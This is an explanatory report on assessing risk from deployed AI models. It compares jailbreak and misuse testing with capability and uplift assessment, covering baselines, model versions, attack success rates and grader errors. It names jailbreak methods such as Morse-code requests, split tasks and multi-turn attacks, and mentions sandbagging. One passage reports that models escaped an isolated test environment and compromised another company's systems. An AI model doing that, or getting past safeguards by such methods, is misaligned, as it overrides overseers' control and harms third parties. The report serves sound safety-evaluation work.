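# Assessing the risk of a deployed AI model: overall capability and prompt-level misuse testing

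## What the two kinds of assessment ask

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. When an AI model is already in use, assessors rely mostly on two kinds of test. In prompt-level misuse testing, they send the model harmful requests, plainly or in disguise, and record whether it complies. In capability-based assessment, they judge the risk from what the model can do when it tries and what effect that would have in the world, whether or not it would refuse. A model can look safe on one test and dangerous on the other, and both results can be correct, because it may refuse a harmful task it is able to do or attempt one it is not.

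### What a deployed model consists of

A deployed model is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the early stage, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and acquires broad knowledge, including some that its developer might prefer it not to have. Later, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, which trains the network to refuse certain requests, among many other things.

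Other software surrounds the network. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, calls the network the AI model and the whole product the AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. In everyday speech, people use "model" for both. This is usually harmless, but it makes a report that "the model" refuses to write ransomware ambiguous. The refusal may come from the network's training, or from a filter in front of a network that would have written it.

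Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use. Developers train model-level safeguards, such as refusals, into the network itself. System-level safeguards surround the network and include classifiers (separate AI systems that read requests or replies and block some of them), usage monitoring and account bans. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. As a safety margin, it set the classifiers to block some requests that it considers benign, and it made this margin wider than on earlier models. A refusal from such a system reflects the developer's choice of what to block and is not evidence that the network lacks the skill.

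A model's safeguards depend on how people access it. A chat product gives them a finished system. A programming interface (API) lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers, sometimes with the option of fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's classifiers and account bans don't apply to downloaded copies, a motivated user can train the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. The same model can also underlie more than one product. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day from the same underlying model.

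### Four questions that are easy to confuse

- Can the model do the harmful task?
- Will it do the task when asked?
- Can someone make it do the task?
- Does its help change the outcome?

Whether a model can do a task is a question about capability alone, and it is often hard to answer. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) cites a finding that putting "Take a deep breath" before a task improved performance. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, a larger token budget (more text for it to work with) or further training. When a model fails, testers have to consider whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right approach.

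Testing whether the model will do the task when asked is simpler, because the tester makes the request in plain words and checks the response. But the result can depend on details that seem incidental. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

Someone determined to get harmful help from a model will keep trying after a refusal. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards. Examples include writing the request in Morse code and splitting a harmful job into innocuous-looking pieces spread over separate conversations. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works for only a few. Testers often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts on which the model complies.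 An attacker can retrain an open-weight model as well as prompt it.

Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than at the baseline, which is what the same actor could do without it, using other tools and models already available. A capable model may cooperate fully and still provide no uplift. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, Anthropic's draft severity scale would rate the jailbreak at zero, even though the model behaved the same way, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

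People make mistakes when they answer one of these questions with evidence about another. A model that declines half the questions in a biology test will score badly, and a careless reader will conclude that it knows little biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from an association of leading AI developers, recommends checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how many results were compromised by refusals. Some testers avoid the problem by switching safeguards off, as the UK government's AI Security Institute did when it ran cyber tests on OpenAI models without the cyber classifiers to measure their underlying capability.

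The opposite mistake is to treat compliance as ability. A model may answer a request for a weapon design at length and get it wrong, and a test that records only compliance will count that answer the same as a correct one. Ability is also different from uplift, since a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the word "dangerous" for a capability that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

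Goldstein and Sastry divide the question slightly differently, asking whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all, how well it serves that use, and whether anyone puts it to that use in practice. They treat jailbreaking as one way to establish that the use is possible. A practical reason to keep jailbreaking separate is that the remedies differ. A developer can often block a jailbreak within the existing product, but a dangerous skill stays in the weights until someone retrains the model, and perhaps after that.

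### From model to harm

A model adds to the harm in the world only if four conditions all hold: it has the capability, someone gets past the safeguards to use that capability, that person or group has the intent and whatever other means the harm requires, and the resulting harm goes beyond the baseline. If any condition fails, the model has contributed nothing to that particular harm, however alarming the others look.

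| Link in the chain | Prompt-level misuse testing | Capability-based assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Little evidence: testers record compliance, and not always correctness | Direct evidence, ideally with refusals out of the way |
| Access past the safeguards | Direct evidence, for the attacks that testers tried | None: the assessor assumes access |
| Actor with intent and means | None | An assumption about who the actor is and what they already have |
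| Harm beyond the baseline | None | Evidence from uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model |

Neither kind of test involves observing real malicious users, so assessors also use threat modelling and evidence of real use. In threat modelling, they work out with domain experts who might attack and by what steps. Evidence of real use comes from monitoring, investigations and incident records. It tends to over-represent clumsy malicious users, because competent ones take care to stay hidden.

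An invented example shows how the links combine. Imagine a harmful project that 100 people attempt in a year, and at which 2 of them would succeed with the tools they already have. A weak model complies with everything, so all 100 get its help, but the help is no better than a search engine's and 2 still succeed. A strong model refuses nearly everything, and only 5 of the 100 get past its safeguards. With its help, though, an attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time. As a formula:

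added successes = attempts × share who get past the safeguards × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

For the weak model this gives 100 × 1 × (0.02 − 0.02) = 0. For the strong model it gives 100 × 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 1.9, which nearly doubles the yearly total. The weak model would fail a prompt-level test outright, while the strong one would have a refusal rate of 95 percent. Perfect safeguards would reduce the strong model's figure to zero. If one of the five instead publishes a universal jailbreak that works for everybody, the figure rises from 1.9 to 38 without any change to the network.

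The formula is crude because it treats every success as equally bad and holds the number of attempts fixed, although more people might try if the model is helpful. The example also depends on a task that takes skill. If the harm were flooding a stranger with abusive messages, the weak model's tendency to comply would matter a good deal, while the strong model's extra ability would hardly matter.

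### History

Red-teaming, or acting as an adversary to find a system's weaknesses, was first used on language models largely to find offensive output. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then flagged tens of thousands of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, who tried to make Anthropic's models behave badly in short conversations and rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to break at larger sizes, while the other three types showed no such trend. The most resistant type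 chose the least harmful of sixteen candidate replies and tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had. They also asked workers how actionable the harmful replies were, but saw no clear signal and left those ratings out. The study could therefore show that a model had given a harmful reply, but not whether its advice would have worked.

Proposals for testing dangerous skills directly took shape in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, called for evaluations of whether a model is capable of extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and for separate "alignment" evaluations of whether it has the propensity to cause such harm. The paper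 listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and deception. As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The new element was this assumption, under which an assessor takes the misuse or misalignment as given and works out what harm could follow. The paper kept the older concern too, including resistance to malicious users among the things that alignment evaluations should check. Several large developers have since built the idea into published safety frameworks through capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must act.

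### The case for each

Prompt-level testing examines the product people use. Customers of a hosted model use it with its safeguards on, so a score measured with them off describes a version they don't have access to. Many real harms also depend more on whether the model complies than on how capable it is. Examples include scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, which are among the misuses that Bengio and colleagues call well documented. Outsiders can run the tests through an ordinary account, and the findings are immediately useful because a developer that learns of a jailbreak can train the model against it.

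A good result on a misuse test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. They describe developers fixing the jailbreaks they know of while attackers keep finding others. They report that success rates for such attacks have fallen but remain relatively high.

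This record is the best argument for capability-based assessment. If determined people sometimes get past a model's safeguards, someone should know what the model can do for them. Such assessment can also cover things that no single conversation reveals, such as how the model compares with the frontier and its strategic significance. The frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given date, keeps moving, and a skill that only one model has today may be common in a year. Strategic significance is a looser term for how far a model's availability changes what attackers, defenders, companies or states can do. Assessors can judge it by the model's distance from the frontier, its reach and cost, and whether anyone can undo its release. Tests on the model are only a start in judging this. Shevlane and colleagues conceded that model evaluation reveals less about risks that depend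 heavily on how a model interacts with society, politics and the economy.

Capability results can overstate danger too. A skill may do little harm if it sits behind excellent safeguards or is useless without a laboratory. Defenders also often need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic chose not to block all searching for software vulnerabilities on Fable 5, because people have to find flaws before they can fix them. An assessor who looked only at capability could not credit a developer for good safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessment leaves out safeguard testing.

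Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the safeguards. The prompt-level test would be enough for someone certain that they would hold, and unnecessary for someone certain that they would fail. For an open-weight model, it is nearly right to assume that they will fail, at least against a motivated attacker. For a model on its developer's own servers, the right level of trust is somewhere in between, and it changes whenever an attacker finds a new jailbreak or the developer blocks an old one.

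## Choosing the scenario and the version of the model to test

Before running any test, an assessor decides which scenario to examine, what to compare the model with, and which version of the model to use. Each decision limits what the results can show, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know what the assessor decided.

### The scenario

"Cyber risk" is too broad to test, because the same model may be useless to one attacker and save another a month of work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommend writing a threat profile that names the actor, the chain of tasks leading to the harm, the tasks where the model's capabilities matter, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state, for example, would use automated vulnerability discovery differently.

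CSIS describes an actor on a ladder below a gate, which is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The rungs are the resources the actor already has, such as expertise, money, materials or staff. A model can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting. The actor's distance to harm is the gap that remains between the ladder and the gate.

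CSIS lists six things for an evaluation to measure. To illustrate them, suppose the harm is the release of a lethal virus, and compare a novice with an equipped laboratory whose staff intend harm.

1. The harmful outcome and its threshold. Releasing a virus is a much higher threshold than writing a protocol that experts consider feasible, and a model might get the novice to the protocol and no further.
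2. The actor and what they already have. The novice has an internet connection. The laboratory has equipment, trained staff and long practice at fixing failed experiments.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens. The novice lacks basic knowledge, but a model that supplies it only exposes the next bottleneck, which is skill at the bench. The laboratory has both already, so the model matters only if it helps with something the staff find hard.
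4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A laboratory that would have succeeded anyway might succeed a year sooner, and a test that records only success or failure would miss this.
5. The human work and physical constraints that remain. For the novice, this is nearly everything. The laboratory may still have to get DNA from a supplier that screens its customers.
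6. Whether the same capability also helps defenders, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

The results that CSIS cites show how much the first two items matter. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but a hands-on laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. In 2026, expert researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate bacteriophages (viruses that kill bacteria), built and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. They needed specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening, so a study that recruited only novices would have missed this kind of help.

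The actor can also be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. For a scenario like this, the assessor lists the tools, permissions and network connections the model starts with.

Developers often don't specify clearly who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that a threshold for automating attacks on well-defended targets may not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Evaluations that don't properly account for experts can then underestimate the risk.

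The choice of bottleneck can also be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but helps with a weapon in some way that nobody tested. An adversary might also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at implementation, to get past a bottleneck that neither model could overcome alone. A reassuring result is therefore reliable only if the experts are right that there is no way around the bottleneck.

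Even a well-chosen scenario is one of many. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk models built from a handful of scenarios may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main routes to harm or comparing countermeasures, but less suitable for showing that a model is safe.

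### The baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so it changes with the baseline chosen. The baseline usually includes other AI models that the actor could already use, but some assessors compare with a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, calls these post-AI and pre-AI baselines and finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

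Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time without AI. Five models then come out in turn, and each raises the rate by 2 percentage points over the one before:

2% → 4% → 6% → 8% → 10% → 12%

The fifth model adds 10 points over the no-AI baseline and 2 points over the fourth model. The 10 points measure how much AI as a whole has helped the attacker, while the 2 points measure what changes if this particular model is released or withdrawn.

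A rule that allowed each new model to add at most 3 points would have passed all five, although the success rate rose sixfold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as especially dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if the total proves too high.

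Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that some companies' safety frameworks let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI thinks measuring added risk is generally sensible, but if every company's framework allowed this, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

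Comparing a model with a no-AI baseline can overstate its risk by counting help that anyone could get elsewhere, and the baseline is getting harder to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, before estimating what language models add. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use it in ways that outsiders can't see. They think that estimating uplift may then require studies with recruited participants.

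An assessor deciding what to do about one deployed model mainly needs to compare it with other available models, but should also report the comparison with using no AI, so that a slow rise in risk stays visible. A model counts as available only if the actor in the scenario could use it. A hosted model from a rival company that would ban the attacker's account within a day is a poor substitute for a model the attacker can download.

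### The version of the model

A test result applies to the version the assessor tested. The table sets out four common configurations. A helpful-only model is a version that does not refuse requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, no helpful-only version exists until somebody makes one for testing.

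| Version tested | What the results can show | What they leave open | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What users get today, including attackers who use the jailbreaks tested | Whether a failure reflects low ability, a refusal or a filter | An ordinary account or API key | Anyone |
| System-level safeguards off | How well refusal training holds by itself and, compared with the public product, what the classifiers add | The model's full ability, since it still refuses some requests | A special API setting, or the weights | The developer and a few outside evaluators; anyone, if the weights are open |
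| Refusal training removed (helpful-only) | Roughly what someone gets after defeating the safeguards | How hard it is to defeat them | A separate version from the developer, or the weights and some skill at fine-tuning | The developer and a few outside evaluators; skilled users, if the weights are open |
| Tools or fine-tuning added | The best available estimate of what a well-resourced actor could do | What better tools or training might bring out later | An API for adding tools; fine-tuning access or the weights for further training | Many people for tools; for unrestricted fine-tuning, mainly the developer, or anyone with enough computing power if the weights are open |

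*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes from a helpful-only model or with the classifiers off. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data or a partial view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change everything inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but when the paper appeared in January, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. Evaluators with no special access have to use the public product, where rate limits may prevent them from running enough trials.

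Evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a low score from a short evaluation is weak evidence of low capability.

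A version's name does not always describe its behavior accurately. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in early 2025, they found that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests, and that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without making clear how often it refused.

The tools and training added to the model should match what the actor in the scenario could use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests working out what that actor could realistically achieve, then leaving some room for techniques to improve after release. Testers often have less time or money than a serious attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends accounting for that gap when interpreting the results, and compensating for it by making the red team's task easier, for example by splitting a complex task into parts.

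### Open and closed models

An open-weight model needs testing without system-level safeguards, since those do not come with the download. A company that hosts the model can add its own filters, but a test of that service applies only to that service. Refusal training does come with the weights, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it. The framework concludes that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. Some of its contributors work at Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, so the recommendation would burden their own company.

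Unless the scenario rules out help from others, the worst-case test is the right one, even if few attackers could remove the safeguards themselves. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues agree that the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else. The cost of running a very large model would still keep some people out, but not a criminal group that can rent the hardware.

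Testing should happen before the model's weights are public. Vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Broader access and an API followed, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Assessors should test at least two versions of a closed model, one with its safeguards and one without. If they test only the public product and it refuses everything, they won't learn what could happen after a new jailbreak, a theft of the weights or misuse of a fine-tuning service. A helpful-only version lets them study those risks, but they still need to test the public product to find out whether its safeguards are good enough for a monitored API. Bowen and colleagues argue that a dangerous model that refuses reliably may be acceptable behind such an API, though not as an open release, so that decision requires both tests. A developer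 that sells fine-tuning should also test what customers can do with it.

### A sample brief

In an invented example, the brief for testing a closed model is to find out whether it would help a criminal group of three people shut down a mid-sized hospital's records system for at least two days. The group can buy stolen passwords and ready-made ransomware and has broken into single office computers before, but it has never managed to get from one of them to the servers that hold the backups, so the test focuses on that step. The evaluators would recruit testers with similar skills, put them on a simulated hospital network, and record how often they reach the backups, how long they take, how often they set off an alarm and how much of the work they still do themselves. Separate groups of testers would attempt the task with no AI, with the best open-weight model already available, with the public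 product and any jailbreaks the criminals could find or buy, and with a helpful-only version that has its classifiers off and can use a command line. Spending on AI would be limited to $5,000 per attempt, about what the criminals could afford. The evaluators would list what the simulation leaves out, including how the criminals get their first password, how they collect a ransom and whether the hospital keeps copies offline. They would then give the model to testers playing the hospital's security staff and see whether they can find and close the same route first. The evaluators would need a new test before applying the result to a state intelligence service or to a target with much better defences.

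## Testing whether prompts can produce harmful output

In the hospital example, one group of testers uses the public product with any jailbreaks the criminals could get. Recruiting those testers is slow and expensive, but the evaluators can cheaply measure beforehand how often the product complies with harmful requests. They write a set of requests, send them both plainly and through known attacks, repeat the attempts, grade the replies and report an attack success rate. The rate depends heavily on what the evaluators count as a request, an attempt and a success.

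### Building the request set

A useful test request asks for something that the actor in the scenario needs and would struggle to get elsewhere. Asking a model what ransomware is would tell testers little about the risk to the hospital, because any encyclopedia has the answer. Domain experts can write useful requests better than general testers can, so FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety, consists of prompts written by experts.

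The test set also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, while model B refuses 90 and 2. Model A looks safer if testers send only harmful requests, but it may be reacting to alarming words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) combines FORTRESS and another set of harmful prompts with separate sets of benign prompts to distinguish better refusal from more frequent refusal. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an English and Korean benchmark, pairs each of its 1,235 adversarial tasks with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. The tasks cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, criminal and financial activity, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. The benchmark also varies the language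 and the national setting separately, so testers can tell whether a model is weaker in Korean or weaker on Korean subjects.

Testers have to choose between breadth and depth. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers only offensive cybersecurity and the kinds of weapons just listed. Developers have spent the most effort on safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, so FAR.AI reasons that a system that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere. That seems right, but a system with excellent safeguards on biology may still help someone harass a former partner, so strong results in the areas tested don't show that a system is safe in others.

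Some of the requests should stay private, because a developer can train a model on a published test and raise its score without making it more robust. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its exact attack prompts partly for this reason and partly because they would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test on their own, although authorised auditors can examine the records.

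### Adding known attacks

Testers send each request to the model as written, then send it again inside one or more attacks. The harmful aim stays the same, so a difference in the results should reflect the attack. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts single-message attacks, such as role-play, into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Testers can use this scheme to state which kinds of attack they tried and which they left out.

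An average success rate over many attacks can hide one that works well. Suppose a tester tries eleven attacks, and ten never work but one works on 80 percent of requests. The average success rate is 80 ÷ 11, or about 7 percent, but an attacker who knows the successful attack will use only that one. Testers should report the most successful attack alongside the average. They should also use one set of requests to identify that attack and another to measure its success rate, because the best of eleven results is partly luck.

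MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners and community submissions rather than inventing new ones. The measured rate therefore probably understates how often an attack would succeed if the attacker could devise a new method or change an old one after watching it fail.

FAR.AI instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. This cost is easier to relate to a scenario than a percentage is, because attackers such as the hospital criminals have a budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that robustness varied substantially between providers and between subjects. The tests used widely accessible jailbreaks, and several frontier models did not meet the leaderboard's standard, which is presented as a minimum.

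### Repeated and multi-turn attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard that fails on 1 percent of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who submits a prompt 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

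Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. The 1 percent might mean that the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the other 99, in which case repeating a refused request achieves nothing. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and worse if their account is banned after the fifth attempt.

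Testers can show whether successes are concentrated in a few requests or spread across many by reporting both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that succeed at least once. Suppose they try 100 requests ten times each and get harmful output 20 times. The rate per attempt is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. If all the successes came from two requests, the model has two weak spots that the developer can examine. If they came from 20 different requests, a user who tried each request ten times could get help with a fifth of the set.

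Attackers can also work through a conversation, using each reply to shape the next message. Cisco (2026) compared single-turn tests (one message and one reply) with multi-turn tests on 15 models. It argues that widely used safety benchmarks understate the risk from persistent users because they are designed to test only single turns. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the MLCommons benchmark does leave out multi-turn attacks.

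Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This threshold seems reasonable but crude. It would trigger a review if the success rate rose from 50 percent in single-turn tests to 66 percent in multi-turn tests, but not if it rose from 1 percent to 15 percent, a fifteenfold increase.

Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often than single-turn attacks partly because a ten-message conversation gives the attacker ten chances. If a single message works 5 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent tries would work about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To find out whether conversation itself weakens the safeguards, testers have to give the single-turn attacker the same number of tries. The distinction matters less for judging the product's risk, because a real user can use either method.

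### Grading the replies

A test with thousands of attempts produces too many replies to read by hand, so it needs an automatic grader. Maple and colleagues explain in a review of earlier work that benchmarks use different graders. HarmBench uses specialised classifiers, JailbreakBench uses a language model to judge whether a reply is safe, and JailTrickBench combines a language model's score with a search for phrases that usually open a refusal. These differences make the benchmarks' success rates hard to compare, even when they test the same model.

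Most of these methods reduce the reply to a yes or a no. StrongREJECT, another benchmark in the review, was designed to address the problem that a model can respond without refusing and still say almost nothing useful. It scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply was. This is an improvement, but a convincing reply can be wrong, and a grader that doesn't know the subject may not notice.

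*ROK-FORTRESS* uses a checklist of one to seven yes-or-no items for each task, with an average of about six. A checklist separates a reply that touches on one harmful point from one that covers five, but it can miss a harmful route that the expert who wrote it did not think of. There is no good substitute for having a specialist read the few replies that would matter most if they were correct.

Automatic graders also make mistakes, which matter most when harmful replies are rare. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 replies, 10 are harmful. The grader correctly flags 9 of those but also flags 5 percent of the 990 safe replies, or about 50. It therefore flags about 59 replies as harmful, or 5.9 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent, and about five out of six flagged replies are safe. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to classify safe replies as unsafe.

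Comparing plain and attacked requests removes some of the error. Suppose the attacks raise the number of harmful replies in the same test to 110. The grader then catches 99 and wrongly flags about 45 of the remaining 890, so the measured rate is 14.4 percent. Both measured rates are too high, but they differ by 8.5 points, fairly close to the true difference of 10. This works only if the grader is equally reliable in both conditions. Attacked prompts can produce odd replies that are harder to judge, and Maple and colleagues had to drop one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because of a limitation in the grader.

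The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of replies, including some that the automatic grader passed, and to publish the grader's error rates with the result.

### When a jailbreak spoils the answer

A jailbreak that gets a model to reply may also make the reply worse. The model may have to play a role or interpret a disguised request while answering a difficult question, so its answer may be vague or wrong.

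Testers can measure how much an attack lowers a model's accuracy, without producing anything dangerous, by applying the same attack to harmless questions of similar difficulty with known answers. They then compare the model's accuracy with and without the attack. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of these questions correctly when asked plainly and 50 percent under the attack. If the attack gets a reply to 20 percent of harmful requests, then roughly 10 percent of harmful requests (0.20 × 0.50) would get a correct reply. This estimate assumes that, under the attack, the model's replies to harmful requests are as accurate as its answers to the harmless questions, which is hard to check.

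No single estimate of how much answer quality drops would suit all jailbreaks. Someone who lies about their purpose in ordinary language still asks the model a clear question, so there is no obvious reason for the answer to be worse. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's covert tests in 2026, described below, are good evidence that jailbroken commercial products can give answers sound enough to worry specialists. An assessor who argues that a particular jailbreak is harmless because its answers are poor should measure how poor they are on the current version of the model.

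### Reporting the rate with its uncertainty

A team that sends 30 requests and gets 30 refusals has an attack success rate of zero, but the true rate could still be fairly high. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a run of 30 refusals would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 percent

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of requests. The table gives the bound for larger tests and shows what a rate at that bound would mean for an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts.

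| Requests sent, with no compliance | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Even 300 refusals in a row do not rule out that a persistent user would probably get harmful output from the product. The true rate of harmful responses may be far below the upper bound calculated from the test, and that bound applies only to requests and attacks like those tested.

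Reusing requests across attacks makes the effective sample smaller than the number of results. If testers put 24 requests through eleven attacks each, they get 264 results, but a request that gets through under one attack is more likely to get through under another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With m at 11 and ρ at 0.5, the 264 results carry about as much information as 264 ÷ 6 = 44 independent ones. For a measured rate of 20 percent, the margin of error grows from about 5 points to about 12. More attacks on the same requests would barely reduce this margin, so testers would need new requests to reduce it much.

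A good report includes more than the overall compliance rate, which on its own leaves out most of what an assessor needs. A report of an invented test might read as follows. On 4 March, with all safeguards on, the product complied with 18 of 3,000 attempts, or 0.6 percent. The testers tried each of 300 requests ten times, and 12 requests (4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 7 percent) succeeded at least once. The best attack worked on 3 percent of the requests. Two specialists read all 18 replies and judged 5 of them correct and useful.

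### The MLCommons benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, from October 2026, tested eight open-weight systems. It used 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories ranging from indiscriminate weapons to defamation. Graders checked the replies for legitimization and enablement, which broadly mean making the harm seem acceptable and helping someone do it. The main result is the resilience gap, the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share under attack.

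Maple and colleagues report that, across all systems and attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The increases were largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Few of the systems had a gap close to the average. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

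A negative gap could mean that the system is robust, that it failed to understand the disguised request, or that the grader erred. The system may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same format. Maple and colleagues list these possibilities but do not decide between them. Because a system that does nothing would pass every safety test, they recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores.

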